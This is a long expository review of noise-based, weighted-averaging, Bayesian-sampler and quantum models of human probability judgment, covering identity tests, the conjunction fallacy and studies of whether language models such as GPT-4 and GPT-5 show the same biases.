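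Costello and Watts report a combined mean of −0.01 for Z1 and Z2, but this averages two deviations from zero with opposite signs. Each is more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values behind it are independent, though values from the same person may not be. The published means are also slightly inconsistent. Z2 equals Z6 minus Z5 for any six answers, so its mean should be −0.27, but the published figure is 3.82. Discrepancies of a few points hardly affect the contrast with 25, but they matter for any claim that the noise cancels completely.

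Another difficulty is that the two experiments imply different values of d. In the model, no average answer can fall below d, because an event that never happened gets an average of d. The second experiment implies a d of about 0.25. In the first, the group that imagined 100 days gave thunder an average of 0.13, so its d is at most 0.13. The same group gave "cold and thundery" an average of 0.22. With a single error rate, the average for a conjunction cannot exceed the average for one of its parts, so these answers require a Δd of at least 0.09.

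### Is a biased judgment rational, and does confirmation matter?

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, pointed out that a judgment distorted by noise is still systematically biased, and asked in what sense it could be rational. Costello and Watts agree that people's answers are not rational, and claim rationality only for the process that produces them. They call a process rational if its answers approach the correct ones as noise falls to zero. Their proposed process meets this standard because its average answer is θ when d is 0. This answers the objection, but the claim is narrower than the title *Surprisingly Rational* suggests.

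Crupi and Tentori also doubted that noise explains the conjunction fallacy, citing recent experiments. The dispute centered on confirmation, which is how much evidence raises a probability rather than how high that probability is. Suppose that 2% of all women are bank tellers and a tenth of those are active feminists, while among women who fit Linda's description 1% are bank tellers and 60% of those are active feminists. The description halves the probability of "bank teller", from 2% to 1%, but triples that of "feminist bank teller", from 0.2% to 0.6%. It therefore supports "feminist bank teller" more, even though that is still the less probable of the two.

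Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) found that fallacy rates rise with confirmation. In the noise model, the fallacy rate depends only on the probabilities and the error rates, so confirmation can affect it only through them. Costello and Watts replied that reasonable values of d and Δd reproduce the results, and Costello and colleagues later described the model as "at least potentially consistent" with those results. The reply shows that noise could produce these data, but showing that noise is the cause would require a case where the two explanations predict different rates.

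### The same identities from a rule of thumb

Nilsson, Juslin and Winman made a more damaging objection in 2016, arguing that a heuristic predicts everything Costello and Watts had found in the identities. In their model, people don't consider how often A and B occur together. They judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, with more weight on the lower one. For "A or B" they put more weight on the higher one.

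In the earlier cloudy and cold example, suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for cloudy and 0.3 for cold, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The answer for "cloudy and cold" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the answer for "cloudy or cold" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. These add up to 0.90, as do 0.6 and 0.3, so Z1 is zero. It would be zero for any pair, because each probability has a total weight of 1 across the two answers.

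The rule also reproduces the human pattern in the other identities. If people apply it to "cloudy and not cold" and "cold and not cloudy", taking "not cold" as 0.7 and "not cloudy" as 0.4, Z2 is zero, Z3 to Z6 are all 0.38, and Z7 and Z8 are 0.76. A rule that ignores how events combine can therefore produce the zeros, the equal values and the doubling, which refutes the argument that no heuristic could make the errors cancel.

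The two models make different predictions for individual pairs. With a single error rate, Z3 equals d for every pair, whereas with weighted averaging it depends on the events, and two events with probabilities of 0.1 would give 0.26 instead of 0.38. The published means for Z3 to Z8 combine all nine pairs, so they cannot show this difference.

Costello and Watts instead looked for a difference in Z1. If compound events carry extra error, average Z1 should rise with P(A) + P(B), from below zero for two rare events to above zero for two common ones. Under weighted averaging, it should be zero for every pair, provided the weights are the same for "and" and "or". In the first weather experiment, among people who imagined 100 days, Z1 averaged 0.09 for cold and windy but −0.07 for frosty and thundery. Across the 12 pairs in both question formats, Z1 had the predicted sign in 19 of 24 cases and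 correlated at 0.58 with the sum of the answers for the two single events.

Part of that correlation could be an artefact, because Z1 includes the same two answers, so a chance error that raises them raises both quantities. The sum of the "and" and "or" answers gives a safer test, because Z1 subtracts those answers and chance errors in them would push the correlation below zero. The correlation between Z1 and this sum was 0.43. The reply therefore answers the objection for the simplest form of weighted averaging, using evidence that the original averages over all pairs did not provide.

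Costello and Watts had also used Z3 to Z8 to estimate d for each of the 66 students, and found that students with a higher d committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. They took this as evidence against weighted averaging, because noise makes the fallacy less frequent in that model. But weighted averaging could also produce the correlation, since people who put less weight on the lower probability would tend to have higher values of Z3 to Z8 and commit the fallacy more often.

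In a 2009 experiment, Nilsson and colleagues asked people each question twice and found more fallacies in the averages of the two answers than in single answers. This seemed to favour Nilsson's account, because averaging should reduce noise and make fallacies caused by noise rarer. Costello and Watts attribute the result to rounding. People answered in steps of 0.1, so the two probabilities being compared often tied, and averaging broke some ties in the wrong direction. In Costello and Watts's simulation with d = 0.25 and the same rounding, the fallacy rate rose from 16% for single answers to 19% for averages.

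### Why fallacy rates vary

Neither basic model can explain the full range of conjunction fallacy rates. Before noise is added, weighted averaging always rates the conjunction as more likely than its less likely part, so it predicts a fallacy rate of at least 50%. The noise model with one error rate predicts at most 50%. Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) found rates between 6.6% and 83.9% for 29 conjunctions in ten scenarios, including Linda's.

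Costello and Watts simulated these data with d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.015.

| Parts of the conjunction | Average fallacy rate, people | Average fallacy rate, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| Both likely | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 30.5% |

The inequality for Δd explains why the first kind has the highest rate. If A is very likely, nearly every case of B is also a case of A, so the conjunction is almost as likely as B. If B is also unlikely, the extra error can raise the average answer for the conjunction above the one for B. When both parts are likely and the conjunction is almost as likely as the less likely part, its probability is usually above 0.5, so the extra error lowers its average answer instead.

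The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costello and Watts chose each of the 29 joint probabilities to bring the simulated fallacy rate near the observed one. They note that probability theory allowed each value to vary by only about 0.15, and say the simulation shows only that the model can match the results.

The model fits people's average answers less well. For the ten conjunctions with one likely and one unlikely part, people's averages were about 0.10 higher than for the unlikely part alone, compared with less than 0.01 in the simulation. In one scenario, people gave the parts 0.84 and 0.21 and the conjunction 0.42, while the simulation gave the conjunction 0.22. A weighted average of the two parts, with two-thirds of the weight on the lower one, is exactly 0.42. A larger Δd would raise the simulated averages, but at Δd = 0.1 the simulated fallacy rates differed from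 the observed rates by more than 30 percentage points on average.

The coloured shapes present a similar problem. When the true proportion for a conjunction was 0.4, people's answers averaged 0.50 in one experiment and 0.51 in the other. Noise that pulls answers toward 0.5 cannot raise an average from 0.4 to above 0.5, however high the error rate. Extra noise can therefore explain much of the variation in how often people commit the fallacy, but not why they rate some conjunctions so high.

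Later experiments favoured the noise model over another rival, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory and in which the answer depends on the order in which people consider two events. When one event causes another, the quantum model predicts frequent fallacies only in comparisons with the effect. Costello and colleagues found fallacies equally often in comparisons with the cause and with the effect, as the noise model predicts.

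Defenders of weighted averaging have since questioned whether it is a poor way to reason. *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* reports that when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, a weighted average can track the true joint probability better than their product does. On this view, weighted averaging can approximate the best available estimate well even though it often produces conjunction fallacies.

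## The Bayesian sampler and how to tell it from the noise model

If a weighted average can be a good estimate for someone with only rough information, an estimate shrunk toward 0.5 might be too. Zhu and colleagues developed this idea into the Bayesian sampler, a model in which people judge a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases, then move the result toward 0.5 because a few cases are weak evidence. The model assumes that people count the cases without error.

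Zhu and colleagues use the example of a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts on sticks. Someone estimating how likely a throw is to knock off a coconut might recall only one throw, which succeeded. The share of successes is 1, but it would be rash to conclude that every throw succeeds. Similarly, a lottery player who has lost every week should not conclude that winning is impossible.

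### From a count to an answer

In the Bayesian sampler, the judge draws N instances and correctly counts the number S in which the event happens. The judge then combines this count with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible probability was before the sample. The prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, whose height at a probability p is proportional to

p^(β − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

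If β is 1, all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. A β below 1 favours probabilities near 0 and 1, and a β above 1 favours those near 0.5. The prior is generic, meaning the judge uses the same one for every question.

If the event's probability is p, the chance of S successes in N instances is proportional to p^S × (1 − p)^(N − S). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, and the result is another Beta distribution, Beta(β + S, β + N − S). The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and the judge reports that mean:

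answer = (S + β)/(N + 2β)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 2β imaginary instances to the sample, half with the event and half without it. After one successful throw, a judge with β = 1 answers 2/3 instead of 1.

An event with an underlying probability of θ happens in Nθ of the N instances on average, so

**average answer = (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)**

In the noise model, random counting errors give an average of (1 − 2d)θ + d. The two averages are equal for every θ if d = β/(N + 2β), because 1 − 2d is then N/(N + 2β). With N = 10 and β = 1, d is 1/12. For an event with θ = 0.2, a judge who counts ten instances correctly and adds two imaginary ones then gives an average answer of 0.25, and so does a judge who misreads one instance in twelve.

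The two models also make the same average predictions for conjunctions and disjunctions. Costello and Watts gave these a higher error rate, d + Δd. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer instances, N′, because each one takes more work to check, which gives the prior more weight. With N′ = 6 and β = 1, shrinkage rises from 1/12 to 1/8, which is equivalent to a Δd of 1/24. The average deviations for Z1 to Z8 are then the same under both models, even where they depend on the choice of events, so these averages cannot distinguish the models.

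Recalling more instances reduces the bias in the Bayesian sampler, because the prior has less weight in a larger sample, but leaves it unchanged in the noise model. With β = 1, the sampler's d is 1/3 for one instance, 1/12 for ten and about 1/100 for a hundred.

### Why shrinkage can improve accuracy

A judge who simply reports the share of N instances in which the event happens has an expected squared error of θ(1 − θ)/N. For the Bayesian sampler it is

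(1 − 2d)²θ(1 − θ)/N + d²(1 − 2θ)²

Shrinkage makes the answers vary less from sample to sample, but it also adds a squared bias to their expected squared error. With N = 10 and β = 1, this error falls from 0.025 to 0.017 for an event with θ = 0.5, but rises from 0.005 to 0.009 for an event with θ = 0.05. Shrinkage reduces the error only if θ is between about 0.14 and 0.86. If all values of θ are equally common, the average error falls from 0.0167 to 0.0139. With a single instance (N = 1), it falls much more, from 0.167 to 0.056.

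The best amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how common extreme probabilities are. Zhu and colleagues estimated this from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in a large collection of British texts, and from the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best-fitting symmetric prior was Beta(0.27, 0.27), which favours extreme probabilities. A judge with this prior and ten instances would have a d of only 0.026.

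Shrinkage makes the average answers incoherent, because they no longer satisfy Z3 to Z8. Zhu and colleagues consider this a small loss, since even raw shares from fresh samples are rarely coherent on any one occasion.

People could have both benefits, however. Suppose someone judging the weather adds β imaginary days for each of the four combinations of cloudy or not and cold or not. "Cloudy" then covers 2β of the 4β imaginary days, while "cloudy and cold" covers β. If the person also draws the same number of real days for every question, the average answers satisfy every identity. The Bayesian sampler instead starts from an even chance for "cloudy", for "cold" and for "cloudy and cold". These priors conflict, which makes its answers incoherent even though the underlying probabilities are coherent.

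Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the generic prior is not the best one when the question is clear, but suggest that people use it because many questions are unclear. For example, success at the coconut shy might only require the coconut to fall, or it might also require the coconut to stay in one piece, which would make success a conjunction of two events.

### Conditional probabilities

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, the judge goes through the remembered days, keeps those read as frosty, and reports the share of these that are also read as icy. Both readings can be wrong. With A for icy and B for frosty, the average answer is

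[(1 − 2d)²P(A∧B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d]

The numerator is the chance that the judge reads a day as both icy and frosty, and the denominator is the chance that the judge reads it as frosty.

In the Bayesian sampler, the judge recalls or imagines only frosty days and counts the icy ones. The average answer is then the same as for any other probability:

(1 − 2d)P(A given B) + d

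The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the correct probability that a frosty day is icy is 0.8. With d = 1/12, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average answer of 0.75 and the noise model predicts 0.46. The noise model's prediction is lower because frosty days are rare, so about 45% of the days that the judge reads as frosty are not frosty.

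The noise model's answers are more distorted, but they are more consistent with each other. Each day is read as either frosty or not frosty, so the two groups together include every day. The weighted average of the two conditional answers therefore matches the direct answer for "icy" on average, as the law of total probability requires. The Bayesian sampler predicts that the weighted average will exceed the direct answer by 0.043 in this example. For events that are common and closely related, it predicts that the weighted average will be lower than the direct answer.

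Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on 59 people at the University of Warwick. Each person answered 20 questions about icy and frosty weather, which is rare, and 20 about "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. They answered every question three times. The researchers calculated four expressions based on the law of total probability, which they call Z10 to Z13. For icy and frosty weather, all four averaged reliably above zero. For normal and typical weather, three averaged reliably below zero and the fourth did not differ reliably from zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts these directions, whereas the noise model predicts zero throughout.

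The researchers also fitted the models to each person's average answers, with a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 people, the noise model for 18, and raw shares for one. The wording could have affected this result, because people may take "icy or frosty" as two names for the same thing. When the researchers left out all the "or" questions, the Bayesian sampler still fitted best for 37 people. The four versions of the law of total probability do not use "or" questions.

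Another experiment, with 84 people, used less closely related events, pairing cold with rainy and windy with cloudy. The noise model predicts averages of zero, and only one of the eight differed reliably from zero. But the Bayesian sampler predicts deviations too small to detect for such events, so this result favours neither model. In the fits to individual people, the Bayesian sampler did better for 52 of the 84.

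The case against the noise model's account of conditional probabilities depends mostly on two pairs of near-synonyms. It also doesn't rule out reading errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that a judge could recall only frosty days and then misread whether some of them were icy. That judge's average estimates would match the Bayesian sampler's for every type of question.

### How much the answers vary

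Even if all their averages match, the two models predict different variation in repeated answers to the same question. The table uses N = 10 for both models, with β = 1 for the Bayesian sampler and d = 1/12 for the noise model.

| Underlying probability | Average answer in both models | Standard deviation, noise model | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0 |
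| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.087 | 0 |

The impossible event shows the reason for the difference. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge never finds an instance of it, so the count is always 0 and the answer is always 1/12. In the noise model, the number of misread instances varies, so the judge answers 0 about 42% of the time, 0.1 about 38% of the time and a higher number otherwise. These answers also average 1/12.

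The Bayesian sampler also limits answers to the range from d to 1 − d (0.083 to 0.917 in this example), whereas the noise model allows any answer from 0 to 1.

In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned the difference in variation into a test. If μ is the average answer to a question, the variance of repeated answers is

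noise model: μ(1 − μ)/N

Bayesian sampler: [μ(1 − μ) − d(1 − d)]/N

Both formulas describe an inverted U, with variance highest when the average answer is 0.5 and lower toward either end. Reading errors change the average and the variance together, so the judge stays on the same curve. The Bayesian adjustment compresses the answers after the count, which lowers the whole curve.

A researcher can plot the variance of the answers to each question against μ(1 − μ) and fit a straight line. Both models predict a slope of 1/N. The noise model predicts that the line passes through zero, while the Bayesian sampler predicts a negative intercept of −d(1 − d)/N, or about −0.008 in the example. The researcher doesn't need to know the underlying probabilities, because the test uses the average answers instead.

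### Conflicting results from the same answers

Zhu and colleagues had already compared the models with the full distribution of people's answers, and the results depended on the sample sizes they allowed. When they limited samples to 17 instances, the Bayesian sampler fitted better in both experiments. When they allowed larger samples, the models fitted about equally well in the icy and frosty experiment, and the noise model was the better fit for more people in the other.

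Many people round their answers to steps of 0.05 or 0.10, which complicates such comparisons. A judge whose lowest possible answer is 0.083 could round it to 0.10, but not to 0. Whether an answer of 0 counts against the Bayesian sampler therefore depends on how the analysis treats rounding and careless responses.

In *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, Powell (2023) reanalysed the 2020 data with a statistical model that allowed for rounding to either step and for occasional random answers. Errors in reading the sample explained the data best. But the best version treated conditional probabilities as the Bayesian sampler does, where the judge considers only cases in which the condition holds. This is the modified noise model that Zhu and colleagues had said would match their averages.

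Sundh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the source of the bias. They analysed both 2020 experiments and two new ones, again with three answers per question. One new experiment covered weather, and the other covered future events such as an early British general election. The table shows the fitted lines and the values of N, β and d they imply under the Bayesian sampler.

| Experiment | People | Intercept | Slope | N | β | d |
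|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, closely related weather | 59 | −0.026 | 0.372 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| 2020, other weather | 84 | −0.007 | 0.150 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.047 |
| New weather questions | 69 | −0.024 | 0.324 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| Future events | 111 | −0.006 | 0.156 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.041 |

All four intercepts were reliably negative, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The estimates of β were close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had derived from the language of probability. To check the method, Sundh and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with a Bayesian adjustment and 100 without. They found a reliably negative intercept in every set with the adjustment and in none without it.

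The inverted U also counts against simpler explanations of the variation. If people followed a fixed rule, such as weighted averaging, and then added the same amount of random error to every answer, the variance would be roughly the same across the scale. The line would then have a positive intercept and a slope near zero. Sundh and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of weighted averaging.

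Powell's analysis fits every answer, so answers outside the range from d to 1 − d count against the Bayesian sampler unless rounding or carelessness explains them. The regression uses only averages and variances. Most sources of extra error would raise its intercept, so the negative intercepts are good evidence of some compression after counting. But this evidence comes from pooled data. Only 76 of the 323 people individually had a reliably negative intercept. Sundh and colleagues expected this with only three answers per question.

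Another difficulty is that the small estimates of N allow very few different answers. With N = 3 and β = 0.24, roughly the values for the closely related weather events, the model can produce only 0.07, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.93. People use many more numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people add some error when they turn a sample into a number, and that they may also weight instances differently. Either process could produce the other answers, but the basic model doesn't include them.

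People may both misread instances and adjust for small samples. Reading errors do not move the line, so the regression would have the same negative intercept with or without them. Sundh and colleagues accept that people may do both, but think the adjustment may leave little bias for reading errors to explain. The identities suggest it leaves more. In Costello and Watts's second weather experiment, Z3 to Z6 implied a d of about 0.25, while the regressions imply an adjustment of 0.04 to 0.08. The people and questions differed, but if the figures are comparable, the adjustment explains less than a third of the bias.

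Sundh and colleagues note that noise in log-odds can also produce both the inverted U and a negative intercept, though the intercepts they observed would require a standard deviation of more than about 0.8 in log-odds. The disturbance of 1 used in earlier examples is large enough, and it also produced deviations in Z3 to Z6 that looked much like shrinkage. Finding both patterns in a language model's answers therefore doesn't show that the model combines samples with a prior.

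### A quantum rival

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both assume coherent underlying probabilities. The quantum model, which makes no claim about physics in the brain, rejects this assumption and lets answers depend on the order in which people consider events. In surveys, for example, the share of people who call Bill Clinton honest depends on whether they were asked about Al Gore first. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* explains this as a change of viewpoint, in which answering one question alters the person's state of mind for the next.

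The model represents the state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a line through the arrow's starting point. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that line, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. Suppose that, after reading about Linda, a person's arrow is 30 degrees from "feminist" and 75 degrees from "bank teller", and that the two lines are 45 degrees apart. The probability of "feminist" is then cos²(30°), or 0.75, and that of "bank teller" is cos²(75°), or about 0.07.

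To judge both together, the person projects the arrow onto one line and then the result onto the other. Starting with "feminist" gives 0.75 × cos²(45°), or 0.38, which is far above the 0.07 for "bank teller" alone. Starting with "bank teller" gives only 0.03. The model assumes that people begin with the more likely event, so it produces the conjunction fallacy without any noise.

*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) combines this calculation with a second stage that turns probabilities into answers. In the paper's quantum sequential sampler, a person starts with a spread of possible ratings centred on 50 out of 100. The ratings then drift up or down the scale, moving upward faster when the underlying probability is higher. A separate parameter can push all ratings up or down, whatever the question.

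Huang and colleagues tested the model just before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 1,451 people online and analysed the answers of the 1,162 who passed an attention check and other screening. Each person judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Each participant made 78 judgments on a slider from 0 to 100, including conjunctions and disjunctions in both word orders.

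People rated 59% of the conjunctions as more likely than at least one of their parts, and 37% as more likely than both. They rated 53% of the disjunctions as less likely than at least one part. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, made fewer of these errors.

Reversing the order of the events in a conjunction or disjunction made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the model, because people who always begin with the more likely event would ignore the word order. But the study therefore did not directly observe the order effects that motivate the quantum calculation. That calculation also can't explain why people so often rated a conjunction as more likely than either of its events. The first projection gives the probability of the more likely event and the second can only reduce it, so these answers must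 come from the stage that turns probabilities into ratings.

The quantum sequential sampler had ten parameters and the Bayesian sampler had nine. Huang and colleagues scored each model by how poorly it fitted each person's answers, plus a penalty for each parameter, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 718.4 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.9 |
| Sequential sampler without the quantum calculation | 618.3 |
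| Quantum sequential sampler | 616.5 |

The quantum sequential sampler fitted 66% of people better than the Bayesian sampler. But a version without the quantum calculation achieved 96% of the improvement in the average score, so most of the advantage came from the way the model turns probabilities into ratings. The quantum calculation still reliably improved the fit for 576 people, about half, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

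Huang and colleagues also fitted the models to some types of question and used them to predict answers to another type. The quantum version predicted conjunctions better than the Bayesian sampler, with an average error score of 184 against 231. The Bayesian sampler was slightly better for disjunctions, at 205 against 210. On Zhu and colleagues' weather data, the two models were nearly tied, at 1,610 for the quantum version and 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler.

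The comparison also used a modified Bayesian sampler. The original allows only a few distinct answers, so a method that scores every answer would reject it after one answer outside that set. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues assumed that people report a random draw from the Beta distribution instead of its mean. With N = 10 and β = 1, this change raises the standard deviation of answers about an impossible event from 0 to 0.077, close to the noise model's 0.087. The election study therefore provides little evidence about whether the original model predicts variation correctly. Huang and colleagues left the noise model out of the comparison because it also allows only a few distinct answers.

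The most unexpected result was that people's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state usually added up to more than 1, when they should add up to no more than 1. Across all the complementary pairs, including those with conjunctions and disjunctions, 72% of the sums exceeded 1. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both predict an average sum of exactly 1. The quantum sequential sampler can match the excess because it pushes all ratings upward, which is another form of a lean toward "yes". People may also have judged the candidates separately, since no question described a Trump victory as "Biden does not win".

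A small change would let the Bayesian sampler produce sums above 1 too. If the judge added β₁ imaginary instances with the event and β₂ without it, the average answers for an event and its opposite would sum to (N + 2β₁)/(N + β₁ + β₂). With N = 10, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, the sum is 1.08. Huang and colleagues did not test this version, so their result counts against a symmetric prior but leaves open whether people combine small samples with a different prior.

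## Do language models deviate in the human pattern?

In people, Z1 and Z2 average close to zero, Z3 to Z6 are clearly positive, and Z7 and Z8 are about twice as large as those. People's repeated answers also vary most when their average is near 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths were the first to look for both patterns in language models.

### The first test

The researchers tested four models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model judged 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold. The other twelve concerned politics, technology and society by 2025, such as Britain having left the EU and Greece having left the EU. The researchers asked for all six probabilities used in the identities.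 They told the models to reply only with a number between 0 and 1, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. They ran the models at temperatures of 0 and 1, asking each question five times at temperature 1.

All four models showed the human pattern in the identities, with larger deviations where the plus terms outnumber the minus terms. The larger model in each family deviated less. The doubling of Z7 and Z8 follows automatically when Z3 to Z6 are equal, so the informative test is whether those four averages are equal. Zhu and Griffiths do not report such a test.

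The repeated answers also followed the human pattern, with variance forming an inverted U that peaked for averages near 0.5. In the larger models, the curve was lower and extended closer to 0 and 1. The Bayesian sampler predicts both changes if a larger model behaves like a judge with a larger sample. But some of the inverted U would appear however the answers were produced, because numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of μ cannot have a variance above μ(1 − μ). Answers that average 0.02, for example, can't vary much.

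### The argument from next-word prediction

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish the noise model from the Bayesian sampler. They favour the sampler because training a model to predict the next word may amount to training it in Bayesian inference.

Their argument starts by treating text as exchangeable, which means that the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order. Coin flips are exchangeable, because three heads and two tails are equally likely in any order. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that predictions about such a sequence can be written as an average over a hidden quantity θ:

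p(answer given prompt) = ∫ p(answer given θ) p(θ given prompt) dθ

For coin flips, θ is the coin's chance of landing heads. For a language model, Zhu and Griffiths take θ to be the underlying probability of the event in the prompt. They assume the model reports θ truthfully, so if θ were 0.3, it would always write 0.3. The chance that the model writes 0.3 is therefore the plausibility of θ = 0.3 given the prompt, and the model's most likely answer is the peak, or mode, of the distribution of θ. They approximate the mode by the mean, which the Bayesian sampler reports.

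Exchangeability describes language poorly because word order changes meaning. Zhu and Griffiths concede that it may not hold for tokens, but suggest that it is a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Even then, θ would describe whatever process produced the text. A document about Greece and the EU is not a series of trials in which Greece sometimes leaves, so inferring the probability that Greece leaves from that process needs its own justification.

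Assuming that a model reports truthfully rules out one of the main possible sources of error, a distortion between what the model has learned and the number it writes.

Replacing the mode with the mean introduces the shrinkage that the argument is supposed to explain. Suppose that a judge with β = 1 counts two successes in ten instances. The mean of the resulting distribution is 3/12, or 0.25, but its mode equals the raw share of 0.2, so a judge who reported the mode would not shrink the answer at all. With β = 0.27, the value that best fitted the language of probability, the mean is 0.215 and the mode is 0.149, which is farther from 0.5 than the raw share.

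At a temperature of 1 this approximation is unnecessary, because the model's answers would be random draws from the distribution and would average to its mean. But the variation would then have a different source. In the Bayesian sampler, answers vary because the judge draws new instances each time. A model that receives the same prompt again has the same distribution of θ, and its answers vary only because it draws from that distribution. If this is a Beta distribution with mean μ and parameters that always add up to M, the variance is

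μ(1 − μ)/(M + 1)

This is an inverted U that passes through zero, as in the noise model, whereas the Bayesian sampler predicts a negative intercept. Zhu and Griffiths fitted curves to the variances but did not use the intercept to choose between the models.

A more basic problem is that Bayesian inference does not by itself make answers incoherent. The Bayesian sampler's answers are incoherent because it applies the same generic prior to each question separately, and nothing in next-word prediction explains why a language model would do that. The argument gives a reason to think that models average over possibilities, but it does not explain the deviations. Zhu and Griffiths present the argument as a conjecture.

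### Other explanations of the same pattern

A model might default to 0.5 when it is uncertain. Zhu and Griffiths rule out a constant answer of 0.5, because answers to the same question vary. But a model that answered 0.5 on only some runs would also give varying answers, and they would still show shrinkage. This could be detected by finding many answers of exactly 0.5 in the individual responses, but not from the averages and variances alone.

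A preference for certain round numbers could also cause deviations. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities, its 960 answers included only eight different values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. Costello and Watts showed that rounding to the nearest 0.05 hardly affects the identities. However, avoiding 0 and 1 does affect them. If a model writes 0.05 for everything it considers impossible and 0.95 for everything it considers certain, Z3 is 0.05 for every pair of such events. The model would then appear to have a reading error rate of 0.05, although it only avoids writing 0 and 1.

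The word "or" is ambiguous, since "rainy or cold" can mean at least one of the two or exactly one. If a coherent model took it to mean exactly one, its estimate of P(A∨B) would be too low by P(A∧B). Z1, Z3, Z4 and Z7 would then all equal P(A∧B), while Z2, Z5, Z6 and Z8, which do not contain "or", would be zero. In the observed results, Z1 is near zero and Z5, Z6 and Z8 are well above it. Ambiguity might add to some of the deviations, but it cannot be the main cause.

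Models may have learned the pattern from people, and this explanation is the hardest to exclude. The models' training text contains many human estimates, and if those are too high for rare events and too low for common ones, a model that reproduces them will show the same bias. One of the 24 pairs, normal and typical weather, appeared in an earlier experiment on people. This explanation predicts the same averages as the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, but requires neither misread instances nor a prior.

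Human text also contains corrections of human errors, so learning from it can make a model look better than it is. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a well-known conjunction problem, in which one option says that a person has a certain job and the other adds that the person belongs to an activist group. Jev chose the correct option in all 500 responses. When the researchers edited the problem, Jev chose the wrong option in all 500 responses and gave the correct one an average probability below 3%. They then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Across these scenarios, Jev was wrong 54% of the time, but it was always right in eleven and always wrong in nine.

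The contrast between the first two problems suggests that a familiar example is a poor guide to how a model handles new ones, although Imperatrice and colleagues point out that the contrast does not prove memorisation. Variation between runs cannot explain the errors in the nine scenarios where Jev was always wrong. But these results don't directly test the identities, because Jev chose between two statements instead of judging each one separately.

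### GPT-5 and the election questions

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared a newer model with people on the 78 questions about Biden and Trump from the 2020 election study by Huang and colleagues. For each of 553 participants, they told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. They repeated the original instructions, including the request for intuitive first impressions, and told the model to answer as if the result were not yet known. GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 1 with its default amount of reasoning and gave 43,134 answers.

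To imitate human memory, the researchers included the seven most recent questions and GPT-5's answers to them in each prompt, rather than asking each question in a fresh session.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Conjunction fallacies that were double (above both parts) | 37.0% | 0.5% |
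| Average gap from 1, two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1, four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction fallacies | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 differs from people in more ways than being less noisy. They think its answers resemble the predictions of the early quantum model, which allows single fallacies but no double ones, satisfies complementarity, and links the two kinds of fallacy. Each of these findings has a simpler explanation.

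Complementarity cannot rule out shrinkage, because shrinkage leaves the sum of the two answers unchanged. But the table shows the absolute gap, which random variation between the two answers would increase. A gap of 0.00004 means the two answers added up to exactly 100 points in nearly all of the 1,659 pairs.

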